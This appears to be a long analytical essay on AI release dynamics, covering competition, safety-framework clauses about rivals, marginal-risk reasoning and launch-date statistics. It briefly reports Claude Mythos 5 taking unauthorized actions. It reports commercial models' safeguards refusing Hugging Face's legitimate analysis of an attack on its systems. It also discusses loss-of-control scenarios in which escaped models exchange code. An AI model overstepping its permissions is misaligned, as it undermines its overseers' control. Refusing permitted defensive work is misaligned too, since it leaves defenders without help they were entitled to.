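The experiment is useful for studying why AI developers follow each other mainly because the researchers set the risk themselves. An opponent's Unsafe choice therefore couldn't teach a player anything about the danger. If it made the player take more risks, the reason was something other than learning about safety. Competition is the obvious explanation, though players might also have been retaliating or copying what looked like a good strategy.

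The design has some major limitations. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment didn't compare behaviour with and without competition. Also, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt many people who had no say in the release.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports a version of the game played by seven language models, including races of three to five players. The models responded differently to risk, opponents and race position, and adding players had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some could recall the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected earnings. So their choices are poor evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

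### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's safety policy provides evidence from outside the laboratory. The company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, but it dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and more responsible ones would no longer be able to study safety or work for the public's benefit. This is the influence argument. Anthropic said that the situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

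When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for more advanced models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. An example of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match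 them. The policy contains no similar promise for a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic could therefore make different decisions about the same model, with the same test results, depending on which competitors were about to finish a similar one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He said it was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, in his view, bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

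*L* and *p* are hard to separate because people may talk themselves into a lower estimate of the risk when they have more to lose by waiting. A developer could then sincerely report that it had become less worried since a rival's launch, and outsiders could mistake this for learning.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would lead others to pause. He thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic similarly argued in June that a pause by a single lab would change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

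Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

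Williams and Freund took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, partly because they had already thought it unlikely to pause. (The old policy had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar protections.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, was harsher. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him saying he had never had any faith in the policy and calling it empty.

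If these doubts were justified, the old commitment might not have stopped a release, and removing it changed Anthropic's behaviour less than critics feared. The episode is good evidence that competition affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it doesn't show that competition caused any particular launch.

### When competition rewards caution

Competition might also push companies towards caution, because customers don't want a dangerous product and nobody wants to be responsible for a public disaster. Anthropic held back several times later in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. After two incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent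 hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

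The release rule can account for this. Trust that a company gains by waiting reduces *L*. If customers care enough, *L* can become negative, and a rival's hasty launch is then a reason to hold back. Fear of a public failure increases *H*, the harm that the company counts. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible.

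However, customers mostly reward the kinds of caution that protect them. A bank has good reason to avoid an AI agent that might leak its data, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Companies also have less to fear from a failure when people can't trace the harm back to them. Competition is therefore more likely to improve reliability and security than to prevent rare, catastrophic misuse.

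The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence, since other news can move a share price on the same day, and investors may have thought that a short delay would do the company little harm. The leading companies' caution has also had limits. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping. Competitive pressure is compatible with all of this if waiting harms a company more the longer it lasts. A company could then pause for several weeks after a frightening incident, but could not wait two years for a safeguard to be built.

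## The case that a rival's release makes one's own less harmful

A developer might also drop a slow safeguard because a rival's model makes the safeguard less useful. The ten-week misuse filter in the earlier example prevents 1.5 units of expected harm, more than the 0.5 units lost to delay, so it is worth building. Suppose Ash releases a comparable model without a filter, and 70% of the harm that Cedar's model could cause would happen anyway. Cedar's filter would then prevent only 0.45 units, less than the 0.5 lost to delay, so Cedar launches without it. Cedar has lost no customers, and its opinion of the technology hasn't changed. In the release rule, only *s*, the share of the harm that a rival's model would cause anyway, has risen.

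A developer that relies on this marginal-risk reasoning may well believe that the world has become more dangerous. Suppose each model would cause 2 units of expected harm if it were the only one available. Ash's launch raises the total from 0 to 2. Cedar's launch then adds only 0.6, bringing the total to 2.6, because Ash has already made most of the harm possible.

### How it resembles learning and competition

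Suppose Cedar's chief executive defends the launch by saying that Ash's model has been on sale for three months. She may mean that nothing bad has happened, so models like this are probably safe. Or she may mean that anyone who wants to do harm can already use Ash's. The first is learning and lowers *p*, while the second raises *s*. An outsider can't tell from the remark which she means, and she may not have separated the two ideas herself.

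Learning from Ash's record and the marginal-risk argument lead to different decisions if criminals use Ash's model in a serious attack. A developer that was learning from Ash's record would become more cautious, but the marginal-risk argument would get stronger, because the attack proves that criminals have a working substitute. If Ash withdrew its model, Cedar would keep what it had learned about safety, but criminals would lose the substitute unless Ash had released the weights.

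Publishing alarming test results for Ash's model would make its launch less reassuring, but would also help Cedar argue that a dangerous substitute for Cedar's own model exists.

Marginal-risk reasoning is also easy to confuse with competitive pressure, since either can lead a developer to weaken its safeguards. Competitive pressure mainly threatens safeguards that take a long time to build or put off customers. Marginal-risk reasoning weakens the case for safeguards against harms that a rival's model already makes possible, even if those safeguards are quick to build. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to overestimate *s*, so the two will often occur together.

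### The clauses in safety frameworks

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared risks with those from competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

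OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gained a detailed clause of this kind in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
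- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition stops two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, though it sets no minimum for how much more protective OpenAI must be. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company adopted a broader clause, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept. The clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures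 and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

Both clauses describe a situation in which the rival has made the world more dangerous, so neither depends on the rival's model turning out to be safe. A developer that relied on one would be following marginal-risk reasoning rather than taking part in a release cascade.

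Google DeepMind's 2024 framework made no comparison with rivals. In February 2025, the company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea that some measures have much less social value unless the whole field uses them. It also said it might lower the recommended security for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The argument is fairly strong for security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if an equally capable model can be downloaded.

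Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison less visibly, in the test for whether a model is dangerous at all. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two models could each make the scenario possible, neither reaches the threshold. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models with downloadable weights. Amazon looks for help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rivals' models. A company using a test like these may never class a model as needing a safeguard, in which case it has no lowered safeguard to announce.

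Other industries often compare risks too, but usually against a different baseline. Under a principle in European transport regulation, for example, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses instead apply when a rival's safeguards are worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

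### Which clauses survived into 2026

Anthropic removed its clause in the February 2026 rewrite that also dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, instead sets rules for using the argument. If Anthropic judges that the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

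These rules make the reasoning easier to see, but they may not make its use less common. The old clause was an exception to a policy of keeping Anthropic's own risk acceptable. The new policy starts from the view that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains no clause about rivals' safeguards. However, OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 clause was presumably still available. If OpenAI used that clause as written, it would publicly acknowledge doing so.

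Anthropic's main public explanations in 2026 didn't depend on rivals being worse. The summary of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from each of four catastrophic threats as low or very low, and justified continued development by those ratings and the good the company could do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi says that edition covered both the total risk and the part Anthropic adds. In September, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explained the safeguards by the models' own capabilities. For example, the safety margin was wider because the models were better at hacking. Neither summary cites a rival's model as a reason for weaker protection.

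Some thresholds avoid the problem by comparing a model with the technology of a fixed year, so a rival's later launch can't make the model look less dangerous. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

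### Misuse and the three conditions

To estimate *s*, a developer must find out whether a rival's model really has the dangerous capability and whether its safeguards are weaker. Companies struggle to answer such questions even about their own products, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Rivals may also exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some safeguards secret, and both would make *s* look higher than it is.

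Williams and colleagues argue that even if a developer had perfect information about its rival's model, lowering its own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions, of which they discuss three.

The argument assumes that attackers know about the rival's model, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable. A terrorist may not know which model is the most helpful and may use a famous one instead. If the famous model belongs to the developer that is lowering its safeguards, he could succeed where he would otherwise have failed.

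Switching to another model is probably cheap in most cases, but not all. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of running models through a long simulated cyberattack. Commey reports that, at advertised prices, it was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price would therefore stop few attackers from switching, but hardware might stop those who want to run a model privately so that no company can watch them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running the downloadable version of its Kimi K3 model.

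**The models don't complement each other.** Williams and colleagues consider this condition the least likely to hold. One model might be better at finding a weakness in software and another at exploiting it, so an attacker with both could do more than with either alone. Cedar's launch would then make Ash's model more dangerous, so *s* in the release rule could be negative.

Modest doubts about these conditions can change the decision. The first developer in the earlier table has an expected harm of 2 and a gain from releasing of 1. If 80% of attackers know about the rival's model and 80% of those can switch, *s* is 0.64, the added harm is 0.72, and the developer releases. If both figures are 60%, *s* is 0.36, the added harm is 1.28, and it waits. Nobody has good data on either percentage.

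### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker refused by one company's model may go to another's, but someone who receives dangerous health advice from a chatbot didn't go looking for it. If Cedar weakens its protections, its own customers face a new danger, even if Ash's customers were already exposed to it. The argument works only for customers Cedar takes from Ash, who would have been exposed anyway. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidents, including harm to mental health and help with suicide attempts, to increase with the number of people using weakly protected models.

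Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, fits the argument even less well. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model like it could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the exact total is 1.99%. The first model had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster anyway, so *s* for the second developer is 0.01. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

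The developer's best reply is that the risks may not be independent. If both companies used similar methods and their models have the same hidden flaw, the second model might fail mostly where the first would have failed too, so *s* would be higher. But the developer would need evidence of a shared flaw to make that argument, and such evidence would be a strong reason not to release the model.

### When withholding a model delays an attacker

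In Commey's comparison of release policies, people acquire substitutes over time. Each group has a rate, λ, at which its members obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld model, by building, buying or stealing one or by using a rival's. The probability that a member has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. For any one group, this probability corresponds to *s*.

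Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, and 0.70 for the many scattered people who defend computer systems. These rates produce the following probabilities.

| Time since the developer withheld its model | Attackers have a substitute | Defenders have a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

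After a year, withholding the model still keeps the capability from 39% of these attackers, but also from 50% of the defenders. Commey proves that if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more capability to whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. If the rates are instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, withholding keeps the capability from 82% of attackers and only 22% of defenders after a year.

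The effect of a release also depends on how useful the model is to each side. If attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, a release still adds slightly more to the attackers after a year.

A rival's release can raise these rates sharply. In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, so withholding a model doesn't delay it and deprives only the defenders. Something like this happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while it was investigating a break-in in July 2026. Safeguards on commercial models blocked it from analysing the attackers' commands because they treated the material as offensive hacking. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

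However, the same release by a rival may do little for an opportunistic attacker with no expertise or special hardware. If his λ is close to zero, withholding the model denies him almost all of its capability while it is withheld. So *s* can range from nearly 0 for such an attacker to nearly 1 for an intelligence agency. A developer that quotes one figure for all attackers has probably chosen the one that suits it. Commey shows that if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, keeping control of the model is better than releasing it to everyone, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

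The model can also show how a rival's launch reduces the value of giving defenders a head start. If defenders get their protections running at a rate μ and the developer waits τ years before a public release, the probability that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's illustrative value of 2.5 for μ, a head start of one year succeeds 70% of the time. If a rival's launch raised λ from 0.95 to 4, that would fall to 38%, and waiting longer than a year would barely help. A developer could reasonably shorten the head start for this reason without having changed its mind about the danger.

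Nobody has measured these rates for a real model. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, but Commey warns that this gap doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to obtain and use a substitute. His results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Across many combinations of values, controlled access was the best policy in 8% of cases when he used narrow ranges and 32% when he used wide ones.

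### When rivals cite each other

Commey's model takes the supply of substitutes as given, but frontier developers supply them to each other. Ash can correctly say that withdrawing its model would prevent only 0.6 units of harm because Cedar's would still be available, and Cedar can say the same about its own. But withdrawing both models would prevent all 2.6 units. If eight more developers each added 0.6 units, each one's added harm would still be below the gain of 1 that justifies a release, but the total would reach 7.4. A more crowded market would probably raise *s* and slow this growth, unless the models complemented each other. Williams and colleagues compare this gradual build-up to boiling a frog. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and several others lower theirs at once.

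Anthropic's current policy defines the argument as one about risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from a rival's model are not unavoidable if the rival would have held it back as part of an agreement. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore be able to show that it tried to reach one.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could say that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, a court would hold all five owners liable.

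## The case that the developers were not reacting to each other

Ash's launch may not have affected Cedar at all, though all the explanations so far assume it did. Cedar may have launched a week after Ash because it finished its model a week later, or because both companies had been waiting for the same thing.

### Why developers finish similar models together

In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes a trend that all developers share. Spending more on training gives smoothly better results, while new ideas and chips keep reducing the cost of reaching any given level of performance. He guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that can spend only half as much as its rival reaches the same level six months later. If the rival spends 20% more, the gap is about seven weeks.

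Amodei thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had between a third and a half as many chips as the major US companies. By the same arithmetic, it should have been six to ten months behind, and he estimated that its V3 model was actually seven to ten months behind. The match is probably partly luck, since DeepSeek used only some of its chips to train V3. He expected US companies to match DeepSeek's low costs soon, without copying it, because they were on the same trend. As the head of a competitor, he had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but that doesn't determine whether his reasoning is sound.

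Developers also share knowledge through published papers and staff who change employers. This happens in many industries. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) cites Agarwal and Gort's study of 46 innovations. The average time before a competitor entered the market fell from about 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to just under 3.5 years in 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort attributed the change mainly to skilled workers moving more often, technical information spreading faster, more potential competitors and growing markets.

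Researchers sometimes have the same idea independently. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 design features that at least three separate research groups invented independently. One is attention, which lets a model weigh the parts of its input against each other. It has five independent origins, or four if the papers introducing it must have no authors in common and address different applications.

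Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found much less duplication in 36,113 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year that had no authors in common but influenced later research in similar ways. Only 162 pairs passed the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic. Huang attributes this to researchers posting drafts online so quickly that the slower team reads and cites the faster team's work instead of finishing independently. Whether slower teams more often cite the faster work or finish independently makes little difference to launch dates, because either way several companies have the idea within months of each other.

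### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps to solve a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Seven months earlier, DeepSeek had published a training method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In this method, the model tries the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The method raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model, R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

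DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025. Its Chinese rival Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later, according to Zheng's *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* (2025). Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* reports that Moonshot had been releasing models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) since November. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch.

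Amodei explains why several companies developed reasoning models at about the same time. The training method for these models was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could produce a good one. He expected this to stop being true as costs rose.

The example is weaker evidence that the two companies weren't reacting to anyone. Amodei also wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1, and OpenAI's success may have encouraged both companies to invest more in the approach. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025).

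DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method probably worked well enough without such copying. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore seem to have worked in parallel with each other, but not independently of OpenAI. They learned mostly about technique from OpenAI, and that isn't a reason to think a model is safe.

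Shared readiness better explains why both models existed in January than why they launched on the same day. In *Emergency Pod*, a podcast about the two models, Labenz noted that they launched on the day of Trump's inauguration, "perhaps not coincidentally". If both companies chose the date because of the inauguration, it was a common shock.

### Shocks that change beliefs and shocks that move dates

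Some common shocks change every developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose Ash and Cedar are both holding back finished models because they think the risk is too high. An independent institute then publishes a study that lowers both companies' estimates of *p*, and both release their models that week.

Cedar became less worried about the danger because of what it learned from the institute, and it would have launched on the same day if Ash had never existed. To an outsider, this would still look much like a release cascade, because Ash launched first and Cedar followed just after becoming less worried.

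Bad news can bunch launches too. If someone publishes an attack that defeats the filters most developers use, *p* rises for all of them and they delay their launches. They may all launch once a fix is available. Similarly, a newly found vulnerability in widely used software makes any model good at hacking more dangerous until the software's maker patches the software.

Other shocks move launch dates without telling anyone anything about safety. The table gives some examples of each kind.

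| Shock | How it could bring launches together | Does it change the estimate of risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on widely used filters | Developers wait for the same fix | Yes |
| Vulnerability in common software | Developers wait for the same repair | Yes |
| Legal deadline | Developers launch before stricter rules apply | No |
| Industry conference | Developers save their announcements for it | No |
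| Arrival of new chips | Developers start training, or can serve more customers, at the same time | No |
| Government order | Developers pause or resume on the same date | Only if it reveals something about the danger |

A government order, such as the US one of June 2026, is hard to classify because developers may wonder what officials know. An order based on secret test results is evidence of danger, but one that applies to every model above a certain size may not be.

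Governments can also affect the supply of computing power. Amodei recounts that the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H800 chip to China under its 2022 export controls, then banned them in October 2023. The ban affected every Chinese developer at once, including DeepSeek, which trained R1 mainly on H800s.

A more ordinary example is 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other. OpenAI also advertised its Codex app during the Super Bowl (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026), three days after the launches. The advertisement gave OpenAI a good reason to launch that week whatever its rivals did, but less reason to choose a particular minute, so either both companies favoured the same time of day or one knew the other's plans.

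A shock that only changes release dates can still make releases more dangerous. A developer hurrying to release a model before a legal deadline might abandon the ten-week misuse filter, just as it might under pressure from a rival.

A shock to beliefs can also start a cascade. Suppose four developers launch because of the institute's study. If a fifth has read the study and also treats the four launches as separate evidence, it counts the same finding five times.

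Shared responses to outside events can account for much of what looks like rivalry. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson studied internal data from ten large drug companies. If the companies had been matching each other's spending, their investments should have moved closely together. But after allowing for shared responses to outside events, they found only a weak correlation. They added that this didn't rule out strategic behaviour, since theories of strategic competition can predict many different patterns. The study also concerned research spending, which companies may decide on quite differently from launches.

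### The drugs that looked like imitations

People have misread drug launches much as they might misread AI launches. A follow-on or "me-too" drug has a similar chemical structure to an earlier drug or works by the same mechanism. *Raltegravir, elvitegravir, and metoogravir* repeats the familiar account that companies are tempted to modify an existing drug to avoid the difficulty of innovating.

DiMasi and Faden (2011) pointed out in *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D* that some of this criticism assumes companies start work on a follow-on drug after the first one has reached the market and sold well. They tested that assumption against the development and patent histories of drugs from five decades, and concluded that "race" was a better description than imitation.

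DiMasi and Paquette had already reached the same conclusion from a study of 72 drug classes. They checked how far each follow-on drug had progressed when US regulators approved the first drug in its class. The table shows their results for the follow-on drugs whose histories they could trace.

| When the first drug won approval | Follow-on drugs already tested in humans | Follow-on drugs already in phase III trials |
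|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

Phase I trials are usually small and mainly test a drug's safety, phase II trials check for signs that it works, and phase III trials test it on many more patients. The critics' assumption was fairly reasonable in the 1960s, but by the 1990s it was wrong for nearly all the follow-on drugs in the study. Some approvals came so close together that the second company couldn't have been copying a proven success. For example, the fertility drugs Gonal-F and Follistim won approval on the same day in 1997.

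A later study from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, where DiMasi worked, covered 40 drug classes. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market* (2015) reports that in classes whose first drug was approved in 2005–2011, 90% of the later drugs had at least started phase I trials or applied to US regulators to begin human testing by the time of that approval. Companies had already filed a patent on every later drug. The first drug approved had often started development after its competitors.

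The 90% figure probably exaggerates how rare imitation is, because the study could include only follow-on drugs that had already reached the market. Drugs take an average of 10–15 years to go from discovery to approval, according to DiMasi and Paquette, so a company that started copying a successful drug in 2008 would still have been developing its version when the study appeared in 2015. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that the share that had reached phase I was only 66% for the whole period 1998–2011. The share must have been lower for the older classes, where late starters had more time to appear.

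DiMasi and Paquette thought this problem was minor in their own data, partly because companies have little incentive to enter a class that already has several drugs. Their figure of 92% for the early 1990s is more reliable than the later ones because follow-on drugs in those classes had at least nine years to reach the market. The drug industry helped pay for this research through unrestricted company grants to the Tufts centre and a trade association's partial funding of the 2011 study. Companies accused of wasteful copying had an interest in the result, although the dates themselves are fairly objective.

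If a drug was in human trials before the first approval in its class, the approval can't be why the company started developing it. But the company may have learned from its rival earlier. *Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside* notes that the first leads for a follow-on drug often come from another company's patent application, which can become public years before any approval.

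The first drug's approval may also have persuaded the makers of later drugs to continue or to hurry. In the classes from 2005–2011, 43% of later drugs hadn't reached phase III when the first drug won approval, so their makers still had to decide whether to pay for large trials. *Enhancing the discovery and development of immunotherapies for cancer* describes a "herd mentality" in which companies are keen to follow once a drug with a new mechanism reaches the market, because the failure rate in phase II is high.

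Evidence on whether companies keep developing a drug after a rival's approval is hard to interpret. *Does market exclusivity hinder the development of Follow-on Orphan Medicinal Products* looked at 120 follow-on drugs for rare diseases in Europe and found only one whose developer had stopped work after the first drug was approved. That company mainly blamed competition from Bayer. The other developers may have continued because a rival's approval encouraged them, or they may have ignored it.

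### Was the model finished before the rival's launch?

Training records, dated safety tests and early-access agreements with outside customers can show that a developer already had its AI model when a rival launched. If they do, the developer didn't build the model in response to that launch.

AI development is much faster than drug development, so the test needs more precise dates. A company can't invent a drug and take it through trials in a month, but in that time an AI developer can retrain a language model to write better code, add a filter or choose a different version to sell. The test should therefore use the date when the developer finished the version it released, which may be well after the main training run ended.

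A few days can change whether a release looks like a reaction to a rival, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google's launch had led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to declare a "code red" and move staff and computing power to ChatGPT. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reports that OpenAI executives said customers such as Harvey and Notion had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". That would mean OpenAI had completed the model before the code red. But the model may not have been ready before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the customers may have tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

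Even perfect dates would not explain why a developer launched when it did. Suppose Cedar finishes its model on 1 March and plans to release it on 10 May, after spending ten weeks building a safety filter. Ash launches on 2 April, and Cedar launches four days later without the filter. Cedar's records would prove that it had the model a month before Ash's launch, but that launch still led Cedar to release nearly five weeks early and without a safeguard for the public. Cedar may have feared losing customers, been reassured by Ash's launch, or thought the filter had become pointless.

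A developer can only follow a rival within days if its own model is nearly ready, so passing the test doesn't count against a release cascade. In the original example, Ash, Birch and Cedar all had finished models. Failing the test doesn't prove that a developer reacted either, because one that was still training when its rival launched might have finished that week anyway.

Cedar could show that it wasn't reacting at all only if it had settled on a launch date and a set of safeguards before Ash's launch, without knowing Ash's plans, and then kept to both. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2 meets this standard only in part. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it was coming out that week. The customers who tested the model could confirm when they received it, but probably not whether OpenAI would have waited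 until January if Google had launched nothing.

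## What release dates can and cannot show

Outsiders seldom know when a developer finished a model or chose its launch date. They do know when the model came out, so most claims that one AI company was responding to another rest on two dates being close together. But unrelated launches would also fall close together fairly often.

Suppose a developer has four rivals, each of which launches a model at random about once every 60 days. Together, the rivals average 4 × 7/60, or 0.47, launches a week. The probability that none of them launches in a given week is e^(−0.47), or 63%. So at least one rival will launch in the week after 37% of the developer's launches, even if the developers ignore each other. If "within a week" also covers the week before, the figure rises to 61%.

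Real launches aren't completely random, since a company that released a flagship yesterday is unlikely to release another tomorrow. Such spacing makes little difference. If each rival launched exactly every 60 days, on schedules unrelated to the others, the 37% would rise to 39%.

### Counting the launches

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between launches was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. In 2026, Anthropic itself launched a model every 29 days, and OpenAI every 35.

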